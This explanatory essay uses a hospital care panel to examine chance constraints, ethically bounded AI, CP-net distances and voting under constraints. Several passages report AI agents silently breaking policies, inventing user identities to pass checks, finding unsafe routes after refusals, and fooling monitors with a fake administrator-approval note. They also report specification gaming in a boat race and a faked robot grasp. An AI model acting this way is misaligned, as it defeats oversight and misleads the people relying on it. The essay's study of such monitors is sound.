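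Ono and colleagues choose the shares of risk and the plan together. They illustrate this with a racing driver who wants the fastest route with less than a 0.1 per cent risk of hitting a wall. A smaller share requires a wider safety margin. If steering errors follow a normal distribution, a 2 per cent share requires a margin of about 2.05 standard deviations, and a 0.1 per cent share requires about 3.09. A good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where cutting close saves time, and a wide one on the straight, where doing so saves no time. When the permitted region has a simple shape without obstacles, a standard optimisation program can efficiently find the best way to divide the risk. Control engineers still use this approach, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

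The method puts risk where it brings the most benefit, which is sensible for one driver on one track. But the steps of a care plan may affect different people. If one nurse looks after two patients at home and the panel limits only their combined risk, the optimal plan may expose one patient to nearly all of that risk. The panel would need to set a separate limit for each patient to prevent this.

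### When no plan fits

*Resolving Over-Constrained Probabilistic Temporal Problems through Chance Constraint Relaxation* (Yu, Fang and Williams, 2015) describes a program that suggests which requirement to relax when no division of the risk works. In the paper's example, a scientist wants an underwater robot to observe a volcanic eruption, expected at about 10:00 with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. It is now 8:00. The robot needs 45 minutes to reach the site, 30 minutes to collect samples and 45 minutes to return. The scientist allows three hours for the mission and a 5 per cent risk of failure.

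To return by 11:00, the robot would have to leave by 10:15, so it could sample only an eruption that started by 9:45 and would fail about 70 per cent of the time. The program proposes 4 hours and 10 minutes, and the scientist offers four hours. That covers eruptions up to 10:45, with a 7.3 per cent risk of failure, so the program proposes raising the risk limit to 7.3 per cent. The scientist refuses, so the program proposes cutting the return journey by six minutes, which covers eruptions up to 10:51 and brings the risk back to about 5 per cent. The scientist accepts.

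The program finds sets of requirements that cannot all be met together. It can resolve a conflict by moving risk between steps, relaxing a time limit or raising Δ. Users state beforehand which limits the program may relax and how undesirable each change would be, and it looks for the least undesirable combination. When a user rejects a proposal, the program adds the user's objection to the requirements and searches again. A later version, in *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty*, can list several solutions in order of preference.

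A care panel could use such a program when its rules leave no permissible plan. Raising the risk limit Δ will often look like the easiest solution because it only requires changing a number, while the alternatives require a nurse, a bed or a faster ambulance. The panel can stop the program from raising Δ by marking it as fixed.

Another solution is to define the limit relative to the safest available action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a safety filter that permits an action if the chance of avoiding harm after taking it is at least a stated fraction of the best achievable chance. The filter therefore always permits at least one action, even when every action is dangerous, so it cannot guarantee any fixed level of safety.

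### What the limit depends on

A chance constraint limits risk reliably only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. Ono and colleagues assume normally distributed errors with a known spread, which may be reasonable for turbulence. There is no comparable formula for how often a relative will forget to charge the monitor. If the true risk each night is 4 per cent instead of the assumed 2, the steps' risks add up to 9 per cent, but the planner still calculates 5.

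Ease of computation can also influence the choice of model. Yu and colleagues tested their program, with a time limit of 30 seconds, on 2,000 simulated underwater missions. It solved 453 when uncertain durations followed a normal distribution and 1,640 when they followed a uniform one. The uniform distribution treated all durations within two standard deviations of the mean as equally likely and any others as impossible. A normal distribution puts about 4.6 per cent of cases outside that range, so the uniform distribution leaves out a risk nearly as large as the 5 per cent limit in the scientist's example.

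For situations without an established model, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that a separate AI system estimate the probability of harm and block any action above a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers what to do when nobody knows which of several plausible theories of the world is correct. Using the theory that predicts the most harm gives a safe upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the correct theory is among them. But if enough of the theories are pessimistic, this method could block almost every action, which was also the problem with banning all risk.

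Δ cannot be calculated, because choosing it is a moral decision. A 5 per cent risk of an unmonitored night may be acceptable for a healthy 30-year-old but far too high for a frail patient. Who may make that decision is a separate question.

A risk limit on each decision is also much weaker than the same limit on many decisions together. If the panel treats 20 patients and each has an independent 5 per cent risk of a breach, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. To keep the risk of any breach within 5 per cent, the panel could use Boole's inequality to set a limit of 0.25 per cent per patient, but perhaps no plan could meet it. Neither limit is right in every case. The limit per patient matters most to the patient, while a hospital that wants to avoid any breach this year needs the limit for the whole group.

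*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a payment service. A monitor checks each proposed call but may miss some violations. To keep the risk of breaking a rule over *H* calls to at most δ, Ray sets the monitor to miss at most a proportion δ/*H* of violations. The guarantee holds only if the violations used to set the monitor's threshold resemble those that occur in use.

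Strict limits can make such a monitor useless. Ray tested 23 language models as monitors on single requests, and with a 5 per cent limit on missed violations, every model had to block every request. The test set contained only 35 violations, and Ray set the threshold using about half of them at a time, too few to certify such a low rate. In a separate test with 949 runs, one monitor reduced successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

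### Checked rules and learned compliance

A machine may also break a rule it has been given. Developers can train a model to follow a rule or state the rule in its instructions, but tests and incident reports from 2026 show that even leading models do not reliably stay within their authorised scope. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a typical failure in which an agent completes the visible task while silently breaking a written policy, and the tool carries out the forbidden call. Mondl and Maisel point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) that neither instructions nor trained classifiers offer a formal guarantee. They use a separate program to check each action against written rules.

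Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a program in *LEANGUARD*. They used Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs, to write rules for simulated customer service at a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Their checker sits between the model and its tools. It permits a tool call only if a rule authorises it, every requirement holds and no prohibition applies, and it refuses the call if information is missing. It reads the facts from the company's records, so a model cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed.

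Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. When the checker explained its refusals, task success fell from 72.7 to 70.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference. On a second set of tasks, designed to trick agents into harmful actions, the checker cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent. It also cut success on legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, largely because the researchers had given the agents no permission to change records. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't measure how often leading models would break these rules.

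The guarantee covers only what the rules express and depends on accurate records. Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether agents had broken the full written policy, including parts they had not formalised. The model found violations in 9.7 per cent of runs without the checker and 5.6 per cent with it. The model makes mistakes, but some of the remaining violations probably involve rules that nobody had written in Lean. Training and instructions are still useful for those rules.

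A checker that relies on a language model to label the facts inherits the model's errors, as the care panel's solver would, and an attacker can cause such errors on purpose. Ray added a short, false note of an administrator's approval to requests that violated a policy. At a fixed threshold, the rate of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested.

An agent that is prevented from taking forbidden actions may still fail to complete its task properly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, even when monitors stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions. Some agents invented user identities to pass a check or found another unsafe route after a refusal. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found, however, that blocking a forbidden action can raise task success when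 the action would have irreparably damaged records.

Checking each action also cannot enforce every duty. Ray proves that no such monitor can enforce a rule like "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without blocking legitimate payments, because the monitor cannot take back a payment if the confirmation never comes. The care panel would have the same problem with a rule that a nurse must phone after the patient goes home.

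*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by checking the whole plan before the agent acts. A language model drafts formal rules from a written policy, and people correct them clause by clause. The agent then writes a plan, and a verification program checks every path through it. For instance, the program rejects a plan that cancels an airline booking before checking whether the passenger has already flown. During execution, a monitor tests each call. If it blocks one, the verified plan helps the agent find another route.

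In 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria's agents followed the formal rules every time, compared with at most 93 per cent for other methods. Since the monitor blocks any call that breaks those rules, this result was almost certain. The agents also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as they did with the best alternative, which is better evidence for planning ahead.

These checkers mostly give a yes or no answer about a particular call or plan. *ProbGuard* (2025) is closer to a chance constraint, because it calculates the probability that an agent will later reach an unsafe state, such as leaving a stove on unattended. Without monitoring, the agent in its experiments broke safety rules in 40.63 per cent of cases. ProbGuard can intervene before a breach occurs, but it relies on a learned model of the agent's behaviour, and an error in that model could make a dangerous course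 of action look safe.

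## Combining one member's preferences with ethical principles

A member can choose any plan that meets the rules and risk limits, but ethical principles may still favour some of these plans over others. For example, the care panel's safety rule allows a patient who takes the drug to recover at home without monitoring, even if monitoring would be better for the patient. A machine that represents this patient needs a way to decide how far to follow the patient's wishes.

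Rossi and Mattei use the term "ethically bounded AI" for systems that are free to search for the best way to reach a goal within limits set by ethical principles. In their examples of systems without such limits, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same targets for points instead of racing, and a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it appeared to grasp the object. Both did well by the measure their designers had chosen but violated an expectation that nobody had written down.

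Rossi and Mattei describe two ways to set the limits. The first is to write the preferences and the principles as separate CP-nets and measure how far apart they are. The second is to learn both from data. *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) argues that keeping preferences and principles separate lets designers decide how to combine them and lets different people supply each. On the care panel, the patient could supply the preferences and the hospital's ethics committee the principles.

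### Measuring the distance between two orders

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, compare two CP-nets by comparing the orders of options they produce. Each pair of options adds to the distance as follows:

- 0 points if both CP-nets rank the pair the same way, or if neither ranks it
- 1 point if they rank it in opposite ways
- *p* points if only one of them ranks it, where 0.5 ≤ *p* < 1

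Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one CP-net ranks gives a distance between 0 and 1.

Suppose the care panel's patient is taking the drug, so only place and monitoring remain to be decided. The patient prefers home to the ward, and no monitoring to monitoring. Home without monitoring is therefore the patient's best option, and the ward with monitoring is the worst. The patient's CP-net does not rank the other two options against each other, because each is better in one respect.

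The panel's earlier CP-net can serve as the ethical principles. For a patient on the drug, it ranks all four options:

home, monitored ≻ home, unmonitored ≻ ward, unmonitored ≻ ward, monitored

| Pair of options | Patient prefers | Principles prefer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| home monitored, home unmonitored | home unmonitored | home monitored | 1 |
| home monitored, ward unmonitored | no order | home monitored | 0.5 |
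| home monitored, ward monitored | home monitored | home monitored | 0 |
| home unmonitored, ward unmonitored | home unmonitored | home unmonitored | 0 |
| home unmonitored, ward monitored | home unmonitored | home unmonitored | 0 |
| ward unmonitored, ward monitored | ward unmonitored | ward unmonitored | 0 |

With a half-point penalty, the distance is 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25.

The lowest penalty *p* the definition allows is half a point, which Loreggia and colleagues use in their experiments. Suppose one person prefers *x* to *y*, a second prefers *y* to *x*, and a third has no preference order for them. The first two people are 1 point apart, and each is *p* points from the third. If *p* were below 0.5, the path through the third person would be shorter than the direct distance between the first two, which is impossible for a proper measure of distance. Any penalty within the allowed range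 can be used, but the choice can affect the result. With *p* = 0.9, the patient's distance would be 1.9 out of 6, or about 0.32.

### Two thresholds

The decision procedure that Rossi and Mattei describe has two steps:

1. Measure the distance between the member's CP-net and the ethical one. If it is below a first threshold, choose the member's favourite option.
2. Otherwise, go down the member's preference order from the top and choose the first option that lies within a second threshold of the ethical order.

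The second threshold applies to single options, so it needs its own measure of distance. Student notes on a lecture about Loreggia's work, *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, describe it as the distance from the best ethical option. A simple way to measure this is to count places down the ethical order, where home with monitoring is at zero and home without monitoring is one place down. The patient on the drug then gets these results:

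| First threshold | Second threshold | Chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | not needed | home, unmonitored |
| 0.2 | one place | home, unmonitored |
| 0.2 | zero places | home, monitored |

In the second row, the patient's preferences fail the first test, but the patient still gets their favourite because it is close enough to the ethically best option.

Now suppose the patient has surgery instead. The panel's CP-net then gives this ethical order:

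ward, unmonitored ≻ ward, monitored ≻ home, monitored ≻ home, unmonitored

The patient's preferences have not changed, but their distance from the principles rises to 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. With thresholds of 0.2 and one place, the procedure rejects home, with or without monitoring, and chooses the ward without monitoring. Under the same thresholds, it lets the patient on the drug do as they wish but overrules the patient who has had surgery, which seems reasonable.

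However, any threshold above zero permits some choices that the principles rank below the best. This is easy to defend for the patient on the drug, who mainly risks their own health. If a machine always had to choose the best ethical option, the patient's preferences would matter only when the principles did not settle the choice. But with a second threshold of three places, the procedure would send the surgical patient home without monitoring, which the panel's safety rule forbids. A panel that uses this method should therefore remove forbidden plans before applying the thresholds.

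The first threshold also gives members a reason to misreport their preferences. A patient who cares only about avoiding a monitor could claim to agree with the principles on everything else. This would reduce the distance, possibly to below the threshold, and the patient would lose nothing they cared about.

*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) reports an experiment on how much members lose when decisions conform to the principles. The quality of the decisions, judged by the members' own preferences, did "not significantly degrade". This is encouraging, but the loss in any application depends on how often preferences and principles conflict and on the thresholds, since members lose little when loose thresholds require little of them. The loss is also hard to measure, because a CP-net records which option a person prefers but not by how much. For example,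 moving from home without monitoring to home with it is only one step down the patient's own order, whether the monitor is a slight nuisance or keeps them awake all night.

### Estimating the distance quickly

Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of options, so nine features give 512 options and 130,816 pairs. Finding out how a CP-net ranks just one pair can take a long search. Loreggia and colleagues show that unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast method can always determine even whether the distance between two CP-nets is zero.

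They therefore offer two approximations that compare the statements in the CP-nets without listing the options. The first, O-CPD, requires an order of the features in which no feature depends on a later one in either CP-net. If a feature has different parents in the two CP-nets, the program splits its statements until they cover the same situations. It then looks for statements that differ:

O-CPD = (sum of 2^(*f* + *m* − 1 − *q*) over the differing statements) ÷ (2^(*m* − 1) × (2^*m* − 1))

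Here *m* is the number of features, *f* is the number that come after the feature in question, and *q* is the number of its parents. For the patient on the drug, place comes before monitoring. The patient's single statement about monitoring splits into one for home and one for the ward, and only the one for home conflicts with the principles. With *m* = 2, *f* = 0 and *q* = 1, the result is 1/6, or about 0.17, while the exact distance is 0.25. The program omits the half point because it ranks every pair, including the one the patient's CP-net leaves unranked.

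The second approximation, I-CPD, does not need a shared order of features. It gives a differing statement more weight when other features depend directly on the feature that statement concerns. For this patient the result is 1/5, closer to the exact distance but still too low.

Loreggia and colleagues lacked data from real people, so they tested both approximations on randomly generated CP-nets with two to nine features, 1,000 for each size. With nine features, the exact calculation took about 33 seconds per pair of CP-nets and the approximations about 27 milliseconds. Another test was to determine which of two CP-nets was closer to a third. When the CP-nets shared an order of features, O-CPD gave the wrong answer about 9 per cent of the time and I-CPD about 13 per cent.

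They also report that the average error is never more than 10 per cent. But their average lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so individual errors may be much larger. For the patient on the drug, O-CPD is a third too low.

Later in 2018, the same four researchers trained a neural network to estimate the distance (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues 2018, *CPMETRIC*). They generated CP-nets with three to seven features and calculated the exact distances between them. They trained the network on pairs drawn from 90 per cent of the CP-nets and tested it on pairs from the rest. For seven features, the average error of the best version was about 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.037 for I-CPD. Judging which of two CP-nets was closer to a third took about 0.14 milliseconds instead of 4.65.

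This improved on the methods of the time, but the network must be trained on exact distances, so it doesn't eliminate the computation needed to find them. The training data also included few pairs of CP-nets that nearly agree or nearly oppose each other, because randomly generated pairs mostly fall in between. A strict first threshold has to separate cases of near agreement, where the network had the fewest examples.

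A different formal language can avoid some of this difficulty. *An Efficient Algorithm to Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees* (Li and Kazimipour, 2018) gives an efficient way to count disagreements between preferences in which some features take strict priority over others. Members then have to state which features matter most, which a CP-net does not require.

### Which disagreements matter

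The distance gives every reversed pair the same weight. A cautious patient on the drug might prefer home to the ward and always prefer to have a monitor, even on the ward. This patient disagrees with the principles about monitoring on the ward, so their distance from the principles is again 1.5 out of 6. Yet their favourite option, home with monitoring, is the one the principles recommend. The patient who refuses all monitoring is just as far from the principles, but wants to be at home without a monitor. The first threshold can't distinguish these two patients because it compares whole orders, even though a decision needs only one option.

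O-CPD gives some disagreements more weight, but the weight depends on the order of the features, not on their ethical importance. Suppose there are nine independent yes-or-no features and a member disagrees with the principles about only one. The exact distance with a half-point penalty is about 0.26, whichever feature it is. O-CPD gives 0.50 if the feature comes first in the order and 0.002 if it comes last. Since the features are independent, the designer may put them in any order. If monitoring comes last, a member who rejects it entirely will pass almost any threshold. I-CPD avoids this problem because it gives 0.11 in every position, but that is still far from the exact distance.

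A designer could instead give more points to serious reversals, such as preferring to leave a frail patient alone. Somebody then has to choose the points, which brings back the single scale for different harms that CP-nets avoid. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) argues that people can assess whether a machine's values match their own only after defining a common space in which to measure the difference. One example is a medical agent that has to consider both the value of a human life and the cost of treatment. The method represents how the agent decides as a list of numbers that people can compare with human values. This may reveal which trade-offs a machine makes, but people still have to judge whether those trade-offs are acceptable.

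Forbidden options can also distort the distance. If a hard constraint excludes a plan, disagreement about that plan no longer matters to the decision, but the original measure still counts it. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) defines a measure for CP-nets with constraints that make some options infeasible. This measure suits a panel that removes forbidden plans first.

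### Learning limits from examples

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns its limits from examples. A parent who sets up a film account for a child, for instance, may find it easier to point out a few suitable and unsuitable films than to write a rule. The paper also mentions a doctor who does not want a system to recommend a drug that usually works, because of the drug's effect on patients' quality of life.

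The agent solves a bandit problem. In each round it sees a description of the situation, called the context, and chooses one of several actions. It then learns the reward for that action but not what the others would have earned. It has to balance trying unfamiliar actions against repeating those that have worked well.

Training starts with a teaching phase. In each round, the teacher presents a situation, the agent chooses an action, and the teacher indicates whether it is allowed. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent starts work and receives only rewards as feedback. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume the teacher may not be available to comment on every later choice.

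The agent thus has two estimates for each action, one of its reward and one of its acceptability. It combines them using a parameter σ between 0 and 1 that the designer sets:

score = σ × reward + (1 − σ) × acceptability

At σ = 0 the agent follows only what the teacher taught it, and at σ = 1 it follows only the rewards. Suppose the agent is choosing between two invented drugs:

| | Reward | Acceptability | Score at σ = 0.5 | Score at σ = 0.8 |
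|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Drug B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The agent chooses drug B at σ = 0.5 and drug A at σ = 0.8, switching at σ = 0.7. The learned limits are therefore soft constraints. If the agent has learned them perfectly, so that every allowed action scores 1 and every forbidden one scores 0, any σ below 0.5 enforces them, because even the highest reward cannot outweigh the difference. When the estimates are uncertain, the difference in acceptability is smaller and reward can outweigh it more easily.

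Balakrishnan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the agent's expected regret, which is the reward it misses by not always choosing the best action. They also tested the agent on real data from two application areas and report that it stayed within its constraints without losing much reward. As with the CP-net procedure, the loss depends on how often the most rewarding action is unacceptable.

### Where the examples run out

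A small set of examples is consistent with many different rules. If every patient in the teaching phase who went home without monitoring had taken the drug, the examples don't show whether going home without monitoring is acceptable after surgery. The agent will still produce an estimate by generalising from those examples.

Part of this generalisation comes from Balakrishnan and colleagues' assumption that each feature of the situation raises or lowers an action's expected score by a fixed amount. However many examples it learns from, such a model can't represent a rule like "prescribe this drug only with exactly one of two other medicines" unless somebody adds that combination as a separate feature.

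*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* examines how an agent's representation of the world affects what it learns from human judgments. The researchers trained bandit agents on people's judgments of actions described in text, covering ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Their results support the view that agents learn values more safely when they represent the world much as people do. This is plausible because an agent that judges similarity as its teacher does will tend to apply an example to new cases as the teacher would. Having similar representations doesn't help when the teacher has no view about the new case.

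The lack of feedback about limits after the teaching phase makes errors harder to correct. The agent uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the plausible range for each action and chooses the action with the highest value. This works well for rewards because an uncertain action sometimes gets a high value, and trying it improves the estimate. But the agent also draws random values for acceptability, so it may try an action it knows little about and never find out that the action was forbidden. If the action brings a good reward, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

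One remedy is for the machine to ask a person when its estimate of acceptability is very uncertain. This would be practical on a care panel, which already includes people who can answer. The machine could then use their answers as new examples.

### Policies over several steps

A bandit treats each choice as separate, but many decisions affect later ones. Rossi and Mattei mention a later extension to tasks with several steps, in which a bandit-based "orchestrator" blends several policies, or rules that select an action for every situation. One policy may pursue rewards while another follows the ethical examples, and the orchestrator determines how much each contributes to the agent's behaviour.

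This makes the agent more flexible, but combining policies can create problems that the ethical policy would avoid on its own. Suppose the reward policy sends a surgical patient home on Monday because the ward needs the bed. On Tuesday the ethical policy takes over and selects monitoring for the patient, but no monitor is available. By itself, the ethical policy would have kept the patient on the ward until a monitor was free. An orchestrator therefore has to consider how each action affects later options, as well as whether the action itself is acceptable.

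Rossi and Mattei also want to combine written rules with learned behaviour. Rossi and Loreggia suggest learning preferences from data and handling ethics with explicit logic, by analogy with fast intuition and slow reasoning in people. This division makes sense for a care panel, because a patient can correct the machine if it misjudges how much they dislike the ward, but a mistake about unmonitored recovery may injure them before they can correct it. A written rule also covers every case it describes, including cases that appear in no example. But the CP-net distance can compare only CP-nets, and in 2018 Rossi and Mattei still regarded how to measure the difference between a set of rules and a learned policy as an open question.

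They also ask what happens when several ethically bounded systems work together. Ideally the combined system would be ethically bounded too, but they think it more realistic to hope that we can learn something about the whole from how the parts behave. The care panel faces the same problem when it combines its three ballots.

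## Voting when some outcomes are forbidden

The care panel could combine its ballots by taking a majority vote on each feature. Surgery then beats the drug, home beats the ward, and no monitoring beats monitoring, each by two votes to one. The panel sends the patient home after surgery without monitoring, the one plan its rule forbids, even though every ballot obeyed the rule.

No member voted for this plan as a whole, because each opposed a different one of its three features. The clinician voted for monitoring, the representative for the drug and the machine for the ward, and the other two members outvoted each of them.

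### Why majorities can break a rule that every member obeys

Judgment aggregation is the study of how groups combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) gives the example of three judges deciding a contract case. The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant broke it. A majority accepts each point, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

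In another of Grandi's examples, 13 voters choose a Democrat or a Republican for each of three political offices. They all assume that a Republican House of Representatives should come with at least one other Republican office. Separate majorities of seven to six elect a Republican House, a Democratic Senate and a Democratic governor, a combination that none of the 13 voted for.

Grandi and Endriss (2013) show in *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation* that, with yes-or-no features and an odd number of voters, majority voting always preserves a rule if and only if the rule is equivalent to a set of bans, each on a single value or a pair of values. The panel's rule bans a combination of three values, so majority voting can break it.

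To prove the result for pairs, suppose a rule bans *a* together with *b*, and the group chooses both. More than half of the members voted for *a* and more than half voted for *b*, so at least one member voted for both. That member's ballot broke the rule, which contradicts the assumption that every ballot obeyed it.

For a ban on three values *a*, *b* and *c* that permits any two of them together, three members can submit these ballots:

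| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Member 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The result breaks the rule even though every ballot obeys it. Larger groups can produce the same result by repeating these ballots. For a ban on more than three values, the members need only agree on the rest. If the three values are surgery, home and no monitoring, the table contains the panel's ballots in a different order.

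The panel could make majority voting safe by adopting a stricter rule, such as keeping every surgical patient on the ward. This bans a pair of values, but also the clinician's plan, which the panel considers acceptable. Votes can also tie if the panel has an even number of members. If two members want home with monitoring and two want the ward without it, a chair who breaks the ties in favour of home and no monitoring creates a combination that nobody chose, even if a rule bans that pair.

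Another way to protect the rule is to require more than a simple majority for some values. If the rule bans a combination of three values, a ballot that obeys it contains at most two of them, so *n* members can cast at most 2*n* votes for the three. If the quotas, the numbers of votes each value needs to pass, add up to more than 2*n*, the three values can't all pass. The panel has three members, so its quotas must add up to at least seven. It could require two votes for surgery, two for home and all three for going without monitoring, which would produce the clinician's plan.

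This puts the burden of proof on the riskier choice. Applying the same quota to all three values works much worse, because each value would then need a unanimous vote. None has one, so the panel would choose the drug on the ward with monitoring, the plan its CP-net ranks last.

Grandi and Endriss also prove that the only procedures that preserve every possible rule are those that always copy some member's complete ballot, though not necessarily the same member's each time. If the result matches no ballot, it differs from each member's ballot on at least one feature. We can pick one such feature for each member, note the value they wanted, and form the rule "the plan must contain at least one of these values". Every ballot satisfies this rule, but the result violates it. For the panel, the values are monitoring, the drug and the ward, and the resulting rule is the panel's own safety rule.

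A panel of ethical members can therefore still make an unethical decision. Unless the panel simply adopts one member's plan, its voting procedure must account for the rules.

### Deleting values before each vote

Grandi, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating CP-nets with unfeasible outcomes*, describe such a procedure. Rossi was one of the four researchers, and the 2016 proposal cites this work as an early treatment of group decisions under constraints. Members express their preferences as CP-nets without cycles, and the group decides one feature at a time:

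1. Put the features in an order in which no member's preference about a feature depends on a later one.
2. For the next feature, delete every value that no longer belongs to any permitted plan, given the choices so far.
3. Vote on the remaining values. Members follow their CP-nets, taking the earlier choices into account.
4. Fix the winning value and go back to step 2 until every feature has a value.

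Suppose that the panel members' preferences about each feature do not depend on the other features. The panel can then vote in any order:

| Order of voting | First result | Second result | Deleted value | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treatment, place, monitoring | surgery | home | unmonitored | surgery, home, monitored |
| monitoring, place, treatment | unmonitored | home | surgery | drug, home, unmonitored |
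| treatment, monitoring, place | surgery | unmonitored | home | surgery, ward, unmonitored |

The three final plans match the ballots of the clinician, the patient's representative and the machine. All three obey the rule, so the repair works, but whoever sets the order chooses the winner. The majority's choice on the last feature is always overruled, so the winner is the member who disagreed with the majority about that feature. Grandi and colleagues remark that all suitable orders give the same result under sequential majority voting. This is true without constraints, but the panel shows that it can fail once the procedure deletes values.

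Dependencies between preferences can break the deadlock. Suppose the clinician favours home only if there is monitoring, and otherwise wants the ward. The panel must then vote on monitoring before place, which leaves three possible orders. No monitoring wins by two votes to one, as before. If the panel votes on place next, the clinician joins the machine in choosing the ward, and surgery wins the vote on treatment. If the panel chooses surgery before voting on place, the rule removes home as an option. Every permitted order now produces the machine's plan. The clinician's first choice is the same as before, but the vote now also uses what they would want without monitoring.

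Members can also gain by voting against their own preferences. Suppose the panel votes on treatment, place and monitoring in that order, and the representative cares most about avoiding a monitor. If the representative votes honestly for home, home wins, and the rule deletes "unmonitored" because the patient is having surgery. If the representative votes for the ward, the ward wins, the rule does not delete "unmonitored", and the patient avoids the monitor. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preference in a majority vote on a single yes-or-no question, but they can in a sequence of such votes, because each result determines which options remain.

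### Choosing the nearest permitted plan

A procedure that considers whole plans does not need an order of features. One possibility is to choose the permitted plan that differs as little as possible from all the ballots together. *Social Choice Methods for Database Aggregation* (2019) points out that such distance-based rules preserve every constraint by definition, provided that they search only among permitted outcomes. Counting one point for every feature on which a plan differs from a member's ballot gives these totals for the panel:

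| Plan | Total distance from the three ballots |
|---|---|
| surgery, home, unmonitored (forbidden) | 3 |
| surgery, home, monitored | 4 |
| drug, home, unmonitored | 4 |
| surgery, ward, unmonitored | 4 |
| surgery, ward, monitored | 5 |
| drug, home, monitored | 5 |
| drug, ward, unmonitored | 5 |
| drug, ward, monitored | 6 |

The forbidden plan is closest to the ballots, and the members' own plans tie for second place. A simple vote on whole plans also produces a tie, since each member's plan receives one vote.

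The panel could break the tie by giving some features more weight. If monitoring matters least, the clinician's plan wins because it overrules the majority only on monitoring. If treatment matters least, the representative's plan wins, and if place matters least, the machine's does. The panel has to overrule one of its three majorities, and neither the ballots nor the safety rule determines which. If the order of voting determines it, nobody has to justify the choice, whereas weights at least make the choice visible. Someone would still need the authority to set the weights.

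### When ordinary voting is enough

Deleting values is unnecessary if the members' preferences fit the constraints well enough. Grandi and colleagues define three ways in which a CP-net can do so:

- It is top-consistent if the member's favourite option satisfies the constraints.
- It is locally consistent if following one of its preferences never turns a partial plan that can still be completed legally into one that can't.
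- It is dependency-consistent if the member's preferences connect any two features that the constraints connect, including connections that follow from several constraints together.

Local and dependency consistency together imply top consistency. Ordinary sequential majority voting always returns a permitted option if every member meets both conditions, all features are yes-or-no, and each constraint concerns at most two features. Top consistency can replace local and dependency consistency here if members have no dependencies between their preferences. The panel's ballots are all top-consistent, but its rule concerns three features, so neither guarantee applies.

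A program can also make a CP-net consistent by reversing the preferences that conflict with the constraints. Grandi and colleagues give a method for achieving local consistency that reverses as few preferences as possible. Reversing preferences may be reasonable for a machine's CP-net. In the representative's CP-net, however, software would be changing the record of what the patient wants, when the panel could instead record that it overruled the patient.

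The running time of the constrained procedure depends mainly on how the constraints connect the features. In general, finding even one permitted option can be NP-hard. If each constraint connects two features and these connections form a tree, the program can delete exactly the values that cannot lead to a permitted option. Each round of deletion then takes time proportional to the number of features times the square of the largest number of values any feature has, and the whole procedure runs in polynomial time as long as the voting rules do. The same holds for some sets of connections that are close to trees.

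When the constraints do not form a tree, a value may remain after the deletion step even though no permitted plan contains it. The group can then reach a feature with no values left and have to undo an earlier vote. The panel's rule is of this kind, but there are only eight plans, so a program can check them all.

Some good properties of the separate votes carry over to the whole procedure. For example, if each vote treats all members alike, so does the procedure. Efficiency may not carry over, so the group can end up with an option that every member likes less than some other permitted one.

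Voting on whole options avoids some of these failures but can be much harder to compute. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, study groups whose CP-nets need not share an order of features. They find that deciding whether a majority prefers one option to another is NP-complete, and that deciding whether there is an option that no other beats by a majority is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These results don't matter for a three-person panel choosing among eight plans, but they may matter for a group planning a complicated course of treatment.

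### Voting with scores

Members can also express their preferences as soft constraints and vote on one feature at a time. *Multi-Agent Soft Constraint Aggregation via Sequential Voting* (Dalla Pozza, Pini and colleagues, 2011) uses votes instead of merging everyone's scores into one fuzzy problem, because merging would rate each option by its worst score. One member's dislike of a value would then count against every option containing it, even if everyone else liked the value, which would in effect give each member a veto.

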